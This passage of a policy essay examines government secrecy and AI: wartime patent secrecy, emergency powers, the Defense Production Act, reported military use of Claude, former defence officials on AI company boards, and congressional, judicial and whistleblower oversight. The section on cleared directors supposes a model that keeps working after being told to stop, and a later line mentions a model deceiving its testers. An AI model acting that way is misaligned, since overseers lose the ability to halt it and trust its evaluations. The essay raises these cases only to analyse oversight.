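Secret inventions can't simply be compared with published ones, because reviewers chose the important ones to keep secret. Gross got around this by using differences in how long inventions stayed secret. The office lifted nearly all the orders at once on 30 November 1945, so an invention filed in 1940 might have been secret for five years and one filed in early 1945 for only a few months. He measured later use by counting how often other patents cited each one, up to 1979. He compared secret patents with others of the same type and year, then looked at whether the difference in citations changed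 with the length of secrecy.

The results depended on who owned the patent:

- Among companies and inventors without wartime research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive any later citation than those from 1940. By another estimate, they received about 1.65 times as many citations.
- Patents owned by government research contractors showed no such effect. Contractors could ask permission to share an invention with suppliers, which may explain the difference.
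- The loss was mostly temporary. Patents filed three or four years later were less likely to build on inventions with long secrecy, but the gap then faded. Gross thinks that secrecy removed a generation of follow-on inventions without causing people to forget the originals.

He compared companies' patenting in the 1930s with their patenting after the war. Companies that had more of their applications ordered secret were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Small companies and those without a government customer accounted for most of the effect. They may have stopped inventing in these fields, or kept inventing and relied on trade secrets. Patent records can't fully separate the two, but either would have left other inventors with less to build on.

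Secrecy also kept products off the market. Gross searched catalogues from the chemical company Du Pont for new technical terms from patents. About 10% of terms from ordinary patents appeared there, but almost none from secret patents did in 1944 and 1946. By 1949 the difference had disappeared.

The orders seem to have kept technology out of public view. New words from the titles of secret patents rarely appeared in books or in other patents until 1945, when their use jumped. But this measures only what the public could read, and Soviet spies could obtain secrets before they were published.

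The way wartime secrecy ended is perhaps the most useful part of this history for AI. In August 1945, when military officials worried about losing particular secrets, the agencies got 90 days to list the ones they wanted to keep. The rest would be released by default. At the end of the year, fewer than 800 secrecy orders remained, mostly on nuclear inventions. Congress made invention secrecy permanent in 1951, and by 2025 about eight times as many orders were in force as at the end of 1945.

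### Emergency powers that outlast the emergency

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which is still in force, agencies must normally renew a secrecy order every year. During a war, an order lasts without renewal until a year after the fighting stops, and during a national emergency, it lasts until six months after the emergency ends.

An emergency can last much longer than the war that caused it. President Truman declared one over the Korean War in December 1950. The fighting stopped in 1953, but the emergency kept its legal effect until September 1978. Secrecy orders could therefore remain in force without annual renewal until March 1979, almost 26 years after the armistice.

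Congress has not declared war since 1942, but presidents have declared dozens of national emergencies that are still in force. Most support economic sanctions, and the oldest dates from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979. Since the 1970s, presidents have had to name the emergency powers they intend to use, so a sanctions emergency probably does not lengthen secrecy orders on its own. But a president could use a national emergency to lengthen secrecy orders on AI research without a war.

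Executive Order 13526, the main classification order, has no provision that makes more information secret in wartime. Its emergency provision instead lets an agency share classified information with people who lack clearances when lives are in immediate danger.

The Defense Production Act of 1950, another product of the Korean War, lets the government put its orders ahead of a company's other orders, pay for new production and demand information from industry. In 2024 the Biden administration used it to require safety test reports from AI companies (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). The government can keep such reports confidential, but the Act does not stop a company from publishing the same facts. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic drop its limits on military use of Claude.

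The Act does not require a war, and recent presidents have used it freely. President Trump invoked it in June 2026 after war with Iran had strained American stocks of interceptor missiles, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026). In his memorandum, he found that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*). This finding meets the Act's test for letting competing companies cooperate under government supervision without breaking competition law. A similar finding could let AI companies agree on common security rules.

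Other uses of the Defense Production Act have less to do with war. In October the administration announced $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, and had earlier set aside up to $425 million for coal plants, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, a critique for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the Act "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention".

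Most of the Act has an expiry date, but Congress keeps postponing it. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and two recent lapses, one in October and November 2025. In December 2025 Congress extended the Act to 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap spending bill, moved the date to 11 December. *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (Smith, 2026) reported that Trump signed the stopgap on 2 September. Another bill would add five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

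Some powers would remain even if the Defense Production Act lapsed. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* lists four sections that do not expire, including those on agreements between companies and on government review of foreign investment. Congress has sometimes ended wartime powers, as in 1953, when it dropped the Act's powers to seize property, set prices and wages, settle labour disputes and control consumer credit. An expiry date gives Congress a chance to end such powers, but it can renew them instead.

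### Claude in Venezuela and Iran

In January 2026 American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. The Wall Street Journal reported the following month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the military had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, a software contractor. Axios reported that the military had used Claude during the raid as well as to prepare for it, but could not establish what the model did. Anthropic would not say whether Claude had been used in any particular operation.

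The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February, a day after Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Journal reported that the American command for the region used Claude anyway, to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. According to The Washington Post, the military's Maven targeting system, which had Claude built in, suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. In March the head of the command, Admiral Brad Cooper, confirmed that his forces were using advanced AI tools to sort through data. He said humans made the final decisions about what to strike.

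Most of this comes from unnamed sources, but several news organisations reported similar uses and an admiral confirmed the general point. The public therefore knows that commercial AI was used to fight a war, but it does not have the models' instructions, the intelligence they were given or a record of how often officers rejected their suggestions.

Those records matter when something goes wrong. On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, according to Iranian officials. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found American forces responsible and pointed to outdated target data. Members of Congress asked whether AI had played a part. A full answer would require target files and software logs, which are presumably classified.

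The military did all this with a company's models, and the government did not have to classify the research behind them. It kept the operations secret, which both full classification and limited secrecy would allow and most supporters of openness would accept.

### Enemies who learn and rivalries that do not end

An enemy that learns how a weapon works can start defending against it. By 1942 British scientists knew that aircraft could blind German radar by dropping strips of metal foil. Commanders held the method back for over a year because they feared that Germany would copy it and bomb Britain. When the Royal Air Force finally used it over Hamburg in July 1943, it lost 12 of about 790 aircraft on the first night, far fewer than usual. But Germany had already developed the same method and was holding it back for the same reason, so British secrecy had led to the deaths of bomber crews without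 keeping the idea from the enemy.

Enemies can learn about AI systems in the same way. An enemy that knows which model an army uses might buy access to the commercial version and test which disguises or false reports fool it. This is a good reason to classify how the army has set the model up, what data it uses and where it makes mistakes. Such secrets lose much of their value when the army changes models, which may happen within months.

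Rivalry with China is different because neither country has declared war, so there will be no surrender after which officials can lift thousands of secrecy orders in one day. Restrictions that people accept as temporary could last for decades, as the rules on Restricted Data have. Gross's results also suggest that secrecy does more harm the longer it lasts.

Aschenbrenner could reply that a government that waits for war will act too late. Fermi's group withheld the graphite figure more than a year and a half before the United States entered the war, and nobody could have taken it back after publication. Nobody can take back stolen model weights either. This is a serious argument for protecting a few things in peacetime, but a weaker one for classifying a whole field, because the physicists of 1940 restricted one narrow subject, ran the system themselves and expected to publish everything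 later.

A government that wanted wartime secrecy for AI in peacetime could borrow the method of 1945. Every restriction would lapse on a fixed date unless an agency listed it and gave a reason to keep it. Two years of secrecy might be enough for most training methods, since even by Aschenbrenner's estimate of progress, a rival using two-year-old methods would be far behind.

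## Former defence officials in the governance of AI companies

Since 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic, which remain private companies, have appointed former security officials to their governing bodies, and the US Army has made several technology executives part-time officers. These appointments could help a company protect its secrets without the government classifying its research. They could also draw the company closer to the Pentagon without a public decision.

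### What each role allows

A company's directors hire and dismiss the chief executive and vote on its largest decisions. The other people discussed in this section have less formal power, though some of them may see more of what the company does.

| Role | What the person can see | What the person can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Director | Board papers, and most company records on request | Votes on major decisions and on who runs the company |
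| Trustee who elects directors | What the company shares, plus notice of certain major changes | Votes on who joins or leaves the board |
| Paid adviser | Whatever managers choose to show | Nothing directly |
| Executive with a reserve commission | The company's work in the civilian job, some of the Army's in the military one | Company matters within the civilian job; only advises the Army |

Army officers ordinarily need to qualify for at least a Secret clearance. The other roles don't require one.

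### Appointments at OpenAI and Anthropic

Paul Nakasone, a retired four-star general who led the NSA until February 2024, has the most powerful of these posts. He joined OpenAI's board and its Safety and Security Committee in June 2024. OpenAI (2024) said it appointed him to help protect its training computers, model weights and customer data, and to learn how AI could help institutions such as hospitals and banks detect cyberattacks.

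OpenAI's board had set up the committee about two weeks earlier, on 28 May, to make recommendations within 90 days. The chief executive, Sam Altman, was one of its four members, according to OpenAI's announcement at the time, but he left it that September. The committee has since gained the power to stop the release of a model, which OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware confirmed when the company restructured in October 2025. According to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer, the committee then had four members, including Nakasone, so on paper a former NSA director had one of four votes on whether OpenAI could release a new model to the public.

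Whitmer doubts that the members have the "intestinal fortitude" to use this power against commercial pressure. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the directors as largely deferring to Altman.

In June 2026, OpenAI's *Our structure* still listed Nakasone as a director of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. Nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board.

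Richard Fontaine joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in June 2025. The trust's members elect some of Anthropic's directors and advise the company. Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He has worked at the National Security Council and the State Department, and spent four years on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon, so he is closer to a foreign policy expert than a former defence official. In announcing his appointment, Anthropic cited the growing overlap between AI and national security, and said that trustees have no financial stake in the company.

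When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it planned for the trustees to elect a majority of the board within four years. The trustees can also remove the directors they elect. But the board makes the important decisions, and a large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Fontaine could argue against a military contract he disliked and later vote to replace directors who had approved it, but he could not cancel it.

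Dan Driscoll has the least formal power of the three. He was secretary of the Army until September 2026, and in November OpenAI made him "senior counselor for national security modernization". OpenAI said he would advise its leaders and outside partners, focus on America's allies, and help staff understand what national security institutions need. *OpenAI hires former US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll for security role* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI had agreed in February to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Driscoll can't vote on that work, but he knows the Pentagon very well.

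Anthropic also formed a national security advisory council in August 2025, whose members included Patrick Shanahan, a former acting defence secretary, and David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA.

Amazon, which makes its own models and is a large investor in Anthropic, put Keith Alexander, another former NSA director, on its board in 2020. Dina Powell McCormick, a former deputy national security adviser, joined Meta's board in April 2025 and became the company's president in January 2026. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had no former defence officials on its board in 2025, but Eric Schmidt began leading a Pentagon advisory board on innovation in 2016, while he was Alphabet's chairman.

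### Executives in uniform

In Detachment 201, a unit of the Army Reserve, people keep their company jobs while they advise the military. The first four members joined in June 2025 as lieutenant colonels, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025):

- Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir
- Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta
- Kevin Weil, then chief product officer of OpenAI
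- Bob McGrew, an adviser at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab who had been OpenAI's chief research officer

That month, the news site Military.com reported in *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025) that the four would not step aside from their companies' business with the Pentagon. Palantir had a $759 million Army contract for AI development, and OpenAI announced a $200 million defence contract within days of the ceremony. An Army spokesman responded that the new officers would not make purchasing decisions and that the Army wanted competition, not favouritism.

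Military.com spoke to nearly two dozen officials, analysts and congressional aides. They strongly supported bringing technical talent into uniform, but nearly all criticised how the Army had done it. Several officials warned that rivals would suspect favouritism in any later deal with these companies. Military.com found almost no systematic oversight of the conflict of interest.

The law already forbids some of what the critics fear. A federal criminal statute bars officers, including reservists on duty, from taking a substantial part in particular government matters that affect their own finances or their employer's. For example, an officer from Palantir could not lawfully help the Army choose between Palantir and a competitor. Broad advice is much harder to police. The first group's work has influenced the Army's basic strategies for autonomous systems, according to the U.S. Army's *Army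 commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026). A strategy may not count as a "particular matter" under the statute, but it can affect for years which products the Army buys.

Three more executives joined in June 2026: Dane Knecht of Cloudflare, Sam Pullara of the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures, and Serkan Piantino, who co-founded Facebook's AI research group. None came from a company that was training frontier models. Driscoll, who was still Army secretary, swore them in and was working for OpenAI five months later.

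Paul Christiano, a senior technical adviser at the government body CAISI, accepted stricter limits when he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee in September 2026. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he will stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations in his government job. This limits what he can do for OpenAI inside the government, but it can't remove anything he already knows about rival companies' models from evaluating them.

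### Expertise, goodwill and surveillance

The best argument for appointing someone like Nakasone is that he knows how state hackers work. For their highest security levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues assume attackers whom few software executives have faced. Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, called the appointment a "huge get" in Axios' *OpenAI adds former NSA chief to its board*, and said nobody in the security community was more respected.

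A respected former official may also get a hearing at an agency that would ignore a stranger, and may recognise a threat before the rest of the board. When OpenAI's models found weaknesses in encryption in 2026, for example, the company had to tell the NSA quickly and discreetly. It is not public whether Nakasone took part.

These benefits have limits. Expertise on the board does not by itself make a company secure. Hacktron's researchers got into OpenAI's code repository two years after Nakasone joined, though the break-in is little evidence about his work, since directors do not configure login systems. Fontaine and a council of former officials also did not keep Anthropic on good terms with the Pentagon, which labelled the company a supply chain risk in early 2026.

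Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor who leaked documents about the agency's surveillance in 2013, saw Nakasone's appointment as a threat to privacy. "Do not ever trust OpenAI or its products," he wrote the next day (Roytburg, 2024, *Edward Snowden eviscerates OpenAI’s decision to put a former NSA director*). He said there could be only one reason for the appointment and called it a betrayal of everyone's rights.

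Snowden offered no evidence that OpenAI planned to give the NSA its users' conversations, but the NSA had bought some records of Americans' internet traffic from commercial sellers without a warrant while Nakasone led it. Nakasone confirmed the purchases in a letter to Senator Ron Wyden in December 2023. People tell chatbots things that would not appear in such records.

But the government can get this data without a friendly director. It can demand users' records from American companies through the courts, and surveillance law lets it compel communications providers to help it monitor foreigners abroad. A director with Nakasone's background might make the company less inclined to fight such a demand. That is a more plausible worry than secret data sharing, and outsiders would find it almost as hard to detect.

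Critics also worry about money. Responsible Statecraft's *Former NSA chief revolves through OpenAI's door* treats Nakasone's appointment as part of the "revolving door", the movement of people between government and the companies that sell to it, and accuses OpenAI of using safety concerns to push the appointment through. Driscoll's case fits this criticism better than Nakasone's. *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that he promoted a switch from custom-built to commercial software as Army secretary, and he now works for a company that sells such software. Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, told Rogelberg that OpenAI hires prominent officials to strengthen its business with government agencies.

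Driscoll may simply have thought that commercial software was better, as many people in the Pentagon do. But an official who hopes for a job in the industry would make the same decisions as one who sincerely admires its products.

### What a cleared director may not tell the board

Suppose military staff using a model on a classified network find that it sometimes continues a task after they tell it to stop. Their report is Secret because it describes an operation. One director of the company that developed the model has the clearance and the need to know, and reads the report. The company's public model may well have the same fault. The director can vote to delay the next release but can't tell the other directors why.

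Contractor rules allow boards to divide in this way. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 117.7 Procedures*, a company must list everyone with authority to influence its management or its classified work. The government can require these people to hold clearances or let the board exclude them. To exclude a director, the board must formally affirm that the person does not need access to classified information and has no power to harm the company's classified work.

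That statement is easy to make when classified work is a small part of the business. It becomes doubtful if the excluded directors can halt the release of the model on which the contracts depend, as the members of OpenAI's safety committee can. The committee oversees safety across the whole company, presumably including its classified work. If frontier research itself were classified, directors without security clearance could hardly oversee the company at all.

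When a director with a security clearance draws conclusions from classified information, the other directors can't check them and have to take the person's word or ignore it. Government officials choose what the cleared director sees, so they could influence the board by sharing alarming reports and withholding reassuring ones, or the reverse. Trustees like Anthropic's would have to judge directors partly on decisions whose reasons they may not be told.

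A company could deal with this in several ways:

- It could seek clearances for the whole safety committee. That could take many months and would shut out any non-citizens, and the government would still decide who needed to know each secret.
- It could ask the agency for an unclassified summary. "The model may ignore instructions to stop" gives the board what it needs without describing the operation. The agency might refuse, or take months.
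- Its engineers could look for the same fault in the public version and report what they find openly. Somebody would first have to tell them what to look for, and that hint might itself be secret.

The summary is the most practical of these, as long as the contract requires the agency to supply one quickly. Large American arms companies mostly use a version of the first method. At Lockheed Martin, for instance, a board committee of directors with security clearances oversees the classified business. But a secret aircraft has little to do with the company's other products, while an AI company may sell nearly the same model to a spy agency and a school.

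### Boards of foreign-owned contractors

The government's most detailed rules about which board members may know what apply to contractors under foreign influence. *§ 2004.34 Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines that influence by the foreigner's power over the company. A board resolution may be enough if the foreigner is a small shareholder who can't appoint a director. A foreign company that owns the contractor outright may have to sign a special security agreement or hand nearly all its voting rights to American proxy holders.

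A special security agreement creates two kinds of director. Inside directors represent the foreign owner and stay away from classified matters. Outside directors must be American citizens living in the United States, with no earlier involvement in the business, according to the Defense Security Service's *Qualifications for Outside Directors/Proxy Holders/Trustees*. They also need clearances and the approval of the service, now called DCSA. The outside directors and the cleared managers on the board form a permanent Government Security Committee. According to *How FOCI Boards Work*, a guide from ISI Defense, which advises contractors, the committee's chair must agree to the appointment of the company's security officer, who advises the committee and works under its authority.

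Outside directors answer partly to the state. According to DCSA's *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities*, they must act in the company's interests but also consistently "with the national security concerns of the United States". They must also ensure that the agency is told of any known attempt to break the agreement, according to the Defense Security Service. Firing them is difficult, and Brower and Capito (2025), in *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation in the Commercial Space Era*, warn companies that an outside director they want to remove may complain to the government about improper foreign control.

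The system lets foreign companies do very sensitive work. BAE Systems, the British arms maker, runs its American business under a special security agreement, and Michael Chertoff, a former secretary of homeland security, has chaired the American board.

Some AI companies may need part of this system anyway because they have foreign investors, such as Japan's SoftBank in OpenAI and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund in Anthropic. A resolution or a similarly light arrangement would probably be enough for small stakes without board seats.

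The full system would suit an AI company badly. It protects secrets from an owner by putting the classified work in a separate company, such as BAE's American business, which can largely run itself. An AI company's public and classified models share weights, researchers and faults, so separating the two would cut off information that a safety committee needs. Directors whom the company can't easily remove would also conflict with how AI companies are now governed. The OpenAI Foundation can replace OpenAI's directors at any time, and Anthropic's trustees are supposed to choose directors who will weigh the public interest, which may differ from what a defence agency wants.

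The duty to report violations is worth copying because it makes clear to outside directors when their loyalty to the company ends. An AI company could similarly require its directors with security clearances to tell the rest of the board, in unclassified terms, whenever secret information bears on the safety of a public product.

### The rules on leaving the Pentagon

No general law stops a defence official from joining an AI company the day after leaving office. The rules mostly restrict what the person may do there:

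- **Matters the official handled.** Former officials may never represent a company before the government on a specific contract or case in which they took a substantial personal part.
- **Contact with the old department.** Senior officials may not try to influence their former department on anyone's behalf for one year.
- **Lobbying.** Since 2017, three- and four-star officers and civilians of equivalent rank may not lobby the Pentagon for two years. The ban includes background work meant for use in lobbying.
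- **Pay from certain contractors.** An official who had a leading part in a contract worth more than $10 million may not take pay from that contractor for one year, even as a consultant or director.
- **Foreign governments.** For one year, senior officials may not help a foreign government influence a decision by the United States.

Nakasone's lobbying ban would have run out in early 2026. Driscoll's presumably lasts until September 2028, and his one-year limit on contact with the Army until September 2027. Neither restriction prevents him from explaining to OpenAI's engineers how the Army works. He can also advise allied governments on using AI, as long as he doesn't help them influence the US government. The rules permit a lot of useful help, including his job at OpenAI as the company describes it.

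The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, has produced the best counts of former Pentagon officials working for contractors. It found that 52 contractors employed 2,435 former senior and procurement officials in 2006. It estimated that at least 422 of them, about one in six, could have worked on contracts related to their old agencies, and at least nine on contracts they had once overseen. GAO stressed that this did not establish that anyone had broken the rules. A later GAO study found about 1,700 such former officials at 14 large contractors in 2019. It also noted that contractors did not have to certify that they were obeying the two-year lobbying ban.

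Nakasone's move was ordinary for someone of his rank. The Quincy Institute, which favours a smaller US military role abroad, found that 26 of the 32 four-star officers who retired between mid-2018 and mid-2023 went to work for the arms industry in some capacity.

The number of former officials at a company doesn't show what they achieve there. In 2014 the economists Simon Luechinger and Christoph Moser studied share prices instead, covering all the Senate-confirmed Pentagon appointees of six administrations. A company's shares tended to rise when one of its people got a Pentagon post and when it hired a former Pentagon official. Investors evidently expected these connections to be worth money. They may have expected favours, or only better judgement about what the Pentagon wants to buy.

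These studies all cover traditional contractors or past administrations. No comparable count exists for frontier AI companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic were founded too recently to appear in most of the data.

### Contracts before and after the appointments

OpenAI took on more defence work after Nakasone joined its board in June 2024. It formed a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril that December, won a $200 million defence contract in June 2025 and agreed to serve the Pentagon's classified network in February 2026. This sequence is consistent with former officials pulling AI companies towards military work. But OpenAI had dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, five months before he arrived, so it may have appointed him because it already wanted government business.

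Anthropic's experience suggests the opposite. In mid-2025, Fontaine became a trustee and the company gained an advisory council of former officials. A few months later, it took a great commercial risk by refusing the Pentagon's terms for using Claude. Either the appointments had little influence on that decision, or people with security experience supported it. Trustees and advisers also have less power than directors, which limits the comparison between the two companies.

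The records that could settle the question are private. OpenAI does not publish its safety committee's votes, so outsiders can't tell whether Nakasone has ever argued for delaying a model, or whether he stays out of decisions about contracts with his former agency. Nor do they know whether Anthropic's trustees had any say in the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Companies could release much of this information without revealing secrets, including which directors hold clearances, which decisions they recused themselves from and how often the safety committee has delayed a release.

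## Who answers for AI work done in secret

A board of directors is only one check on an AI company. Congress, courts, government auditors, employees, investors and reporters can also find out what the company is doing and object. Classification leaves these checks in place, but fewer people can use them, and those people can reveal less. The table compares ordinary company work, including trade secrets, with classified work.

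| Check | Ordinary company work | Classified work |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | Committees can hold public hearings and demand records | A few committees hear about it behind closed doors |
| Courts | Can order a company to hand over documents | The government can withhold evidence, which may end the case |
| Inspectors general | Can examine only the company's dealings with government | Can read secret files, within limits |
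| Employees | Risk their jobs or a lawsuit if they speak out | Risk prison if they speak outside approved channels |
| Investors | Can question managers and sue them | Receive accounts that leave out the secret facts |
| Press and public | Can test the product and interview staff | Depend on leaks and official releases |

### Congress and inspectors general

Members of Congress don't need security clearances, but few of them see the most sensitive secrets. The president must keep the intelligence committees, one in each chamber, informed about intelligence activities. For some covert operations, the president can limit briefings to eight congressional leaders. The defence secretary can restrict reports on the most closely guarded special access programs to a similar number. If a frontier AI project had that status, more than 500 of the 535 members would know nothing about it.

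The few people briefed on secret work may not be able to judge it. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a restricted briefing on an NSA program that monitored some Americans' communications without court orders. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not evaluate the program because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff. A senator reading a secret report on whether an AI model deceives its testers would need technical help even more.

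Members also have trouble warning the public. At an open hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least not knowingly. Wyden knew this was wrong but could not say so, and the public found out three months later from Edward Snowden's leaks.

Inspectors general, who audit government departments from the inside, can read classified files and question the people doing the work. In 2009 five of them published an unclassified report on the program that had troubled Rockefeller. They found that from 2001 to 2003 only one lawyer in the Justice Department office responsible for judging the program's legality knew about it. This compartmentalisation weakened the government's own legal review. When other lawyers read his opinions, they found serious mistakes,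 and the government changed the program.

But inspectors general are not fully independent. The defence secretary can stop an investigation by the Pentagon's inspector general if it involves intelligence or military plans, though he must give Congress his reasons. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

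### The state secrets privilege

Lawsuits can force a company to reveal a great deal. In 2025, lawyers for Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI, questioned its former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, under oath. Sutskever described a 52-page memo that accused Sam Altman of a pattern of lying. He had written it for the company's independent directors before they dismissed Altman in 2023. In a case involving military secrets, the government can use the state secrets privilege to block such evidence.

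The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). In 1948 an Air Force B-29 bomber carrying secret electronic equipment crashed near Waycross, Georgia, and killed nine of the 13 people on board. The widows of three civilian engineers sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused to show it even to the judge in private, so the judge ruled for the widows.

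The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three. It held that the head of the department must claim the privilege formally, and that a court should accept the claim if there is a reasonable danger that the evidence would expose military secrets. It also held that a judge should not insist on reading the document if the circumstances make that danger clear enough, and the justices ruled without reading the one in this case.

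In 2000 Judith Loether, whose father had died in the crash, obtained the declassified report. It contained almost nothing about the secret equipment. It described an engine fire and showed that the Air Force had not fitted heat shields that its own orders required. An appeals court refused to reopen the case in 2005, partly because ordinary details of how a B-29 worked might have been sensitive in the early Cold War. Even if they were, a judge who read the report might have found a way to separate those details from the evidence of negligence that the widows needed.

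In an AI case, the system's logs would take the place of the accident report. Suppose a drone guided by a classified model crashes in training and kills a contractor's employee. The family would need to know what the model did and whether its developer had warned of the fault. If the Pentagon claimed the state secrets privilege, a judge could accept a sworn statement without reading the logs, and the family might have to drop the case.

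The privilege can also leave a company without a remedy. The Navy cancelled a contract for a stealth aircraft in 1991 and demanded about $1.35 billion back. The manufacturers argued that the government had caused the delays by withholding what it knew about stealth technology. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled that no court could resolve the dispute without exposing secrets, and left both sides where they had stood when the lawsuit began. An AI company that accused the Pentagon of secretly breaking a contract could get the same result.

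### Investors and reporters

Securities rules let companies leave classified facts out of public filings. In July 2025 Lockheed Martin reported a $950 million loss on a classified programme in its aircraft division, without saying what it was building. Shareholders knew the size of the loss but could not judge whether managers were to blame. An AI company that had to withdraw a faulty model from a secret network could leave its investors equally uninformed.

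Reporters have found out more, including about the use of Claude in Venezuela and Iran. But their unnamed sources choose what to tell them, and readers usually can't check their accounts against the records.

### Employees who report a danger

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter pointing out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the dangers the signatories feared were not yet illegal.

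California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly closes this gap. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further, but Congress has not passed it. The table compares both with the channels for classified information.

| | SB 53 | Proposed federal act | Classified channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees who assess or manage serious safety risks | AI company employees, and contractors in at least one version | Government employees and contractors |
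| What they can report | Breaches of SB 53, or a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage | Illegal acts, or a "substantial and specific" danger to the public or national security | Illegal acts, serious abuses and specific dangers to the public |
| Who can receive it | Certain managers, the state attorney general, federal authorities | Managers, regulators, the Justice Department, Congress | Supervisors, inspectors general, the intelligence committees |
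| What they can do about retaliation | Sue the company | Complain to the Labor Department, then sue | Complain to an inspector general |

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the federal bill in May 2025. PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Bill Overview* lists it as still in committee. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues call this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. Congress had not finished the defence bill by early December.

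SB 53 protects fewer whistleblowers than its supporters wanted. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer who trains models but has no safety duties may not be covered. The law would help even less with secret government work, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activities. An employee who took classified information to California's attorney general could also be committing a crime, since state officials have no automatic right to see it.

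In the classified system, an employee can take an urgent concern to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. An employee who wants to contact the committees directly must first tell the agency and follow its instructions for doing so securely. These rules have a sound purpose, because a working attack on hospital software can't be made secret again once someone reveals it. But they let the agency learn of a complaint before Congress does.

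Using the approved channels doesn't always protect a career. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, complained about waste and surveillance to his superiors, the Pentagon's inspector general and congressional staff. He later talked to a newspaper reporter, though he said he passed on nothing classified. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act in 2010. They dropped those charges the next year and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, but he had already lost his job. An agency can also revoke a person's clearance, and under *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) courts rarely review that decision.

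### Objections to the unpublished framework

The framework for testing frontier models is the clearest case of secret oversight that affects commercial AI. According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), officials finished it by 1 August, but the White House would not even say when companies would use it.

Developers don't know the threshold, and Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, adds that outsiders can't tell whether officials apply it consistently. Hickok contrasts this with drug approval and vehicle safety, where the government publishes its criteria and keeps records that judges and independent experts can examine. The executive order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress or give the Government Accountability Office a role. Within days of the order, Hickok writes, the administration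 asked CAISI, the civilian testing body, to stop publishing its own model assessments.

The White House previewed its AI review framework with selected companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, an article for The Next Web. This gives large companies an advantage because they can plan their testing and release dates around rules that smaller competitors have to guess. More than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework.

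A company also has no clear way to contest a refusal. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group at the government's request, and officials approved a wide release about two weeks later. Adam Conner describes this in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He thinks OpenAI had noticed what happened to Anthropic when the government imposed export controls. Conner had called the arrangement de facto licensing, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion.

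Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit scheme with no basis in statute. But a company that agrees to a request has no order to challenge, so a judge may never consider the lack of legal authority.

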